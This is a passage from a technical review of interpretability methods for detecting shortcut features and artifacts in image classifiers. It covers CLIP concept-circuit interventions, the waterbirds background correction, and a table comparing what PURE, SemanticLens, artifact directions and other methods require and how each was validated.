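There is better evidence that the connections affect the network's predictions. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues fixed the ten most strongly connected features at their average activations. When they ranked connections by weight multiplied by how often the two features are active together, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Fixing random features did not lower accuracy. When they ranked connections by weight alone, accuracy fell only to 48%, which confirms that some large weights have little effect.

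They also tried to stop a CLIP-based classifier from using the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They identified the features that contributed to predictions on pictures with water and on pictures with land, then fixed those that appeared in only one of the two sets. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% to 56% for SAEs. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. This correction requires knowing the background of each training picture. The transcoder also only indirectly represents attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between patches. A person still has to interpret the features.

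### Labels, evidence of use and validation

The table compares what each method requires and how its developers tested it.

| Method | Labels or descriptions needed | Evidence that the network uses the concept | Main validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | None, but needs images | None for the final prediction | CLIP similarity within and between groups |
| SemanticLens | Written lists of valid and spurious concepts | Each unit's contribution to the class score | Generated ox pictures and artifacts added to skin images |
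| Artifact directions (Pahde and colleagues) | A few images of the artifact, with labels that a person corrects | None from the direction alone | Artifact labels and planted artifacts |
| Claude's scores for X-ray features | Diagnoses to choose features, and drain labels for the correction | Higher accuracy after penalizing reliance on the features | 100 test patients |
| Concept circuits | Images of each class, and background labels for the correction | Connection weights and loss of accuracy when features are fixed | Two known shortcuts and the waterbird pictures |

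PURE comes closest to DORA in needing no names or labels, but neither method shows whether a concept affects the final prediction. The other methods can provide evidence of this when researchers combine them with an intervention, such as adding the artifact to an image or preventing the network from using a feature. These interventions require a candidate artifact, so they can confirm what a search finds but can't replace the search.

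The validation results measure different things, so they don't show which method would find the most unknown artifacts. A fairer comparison would test every method on the same networks with planted artifacts, using the same images and the same amount of human inspection time. One artifact should appear in almost every image of a class, since outlier searches and the concept-circuit method may both treat it as normal.
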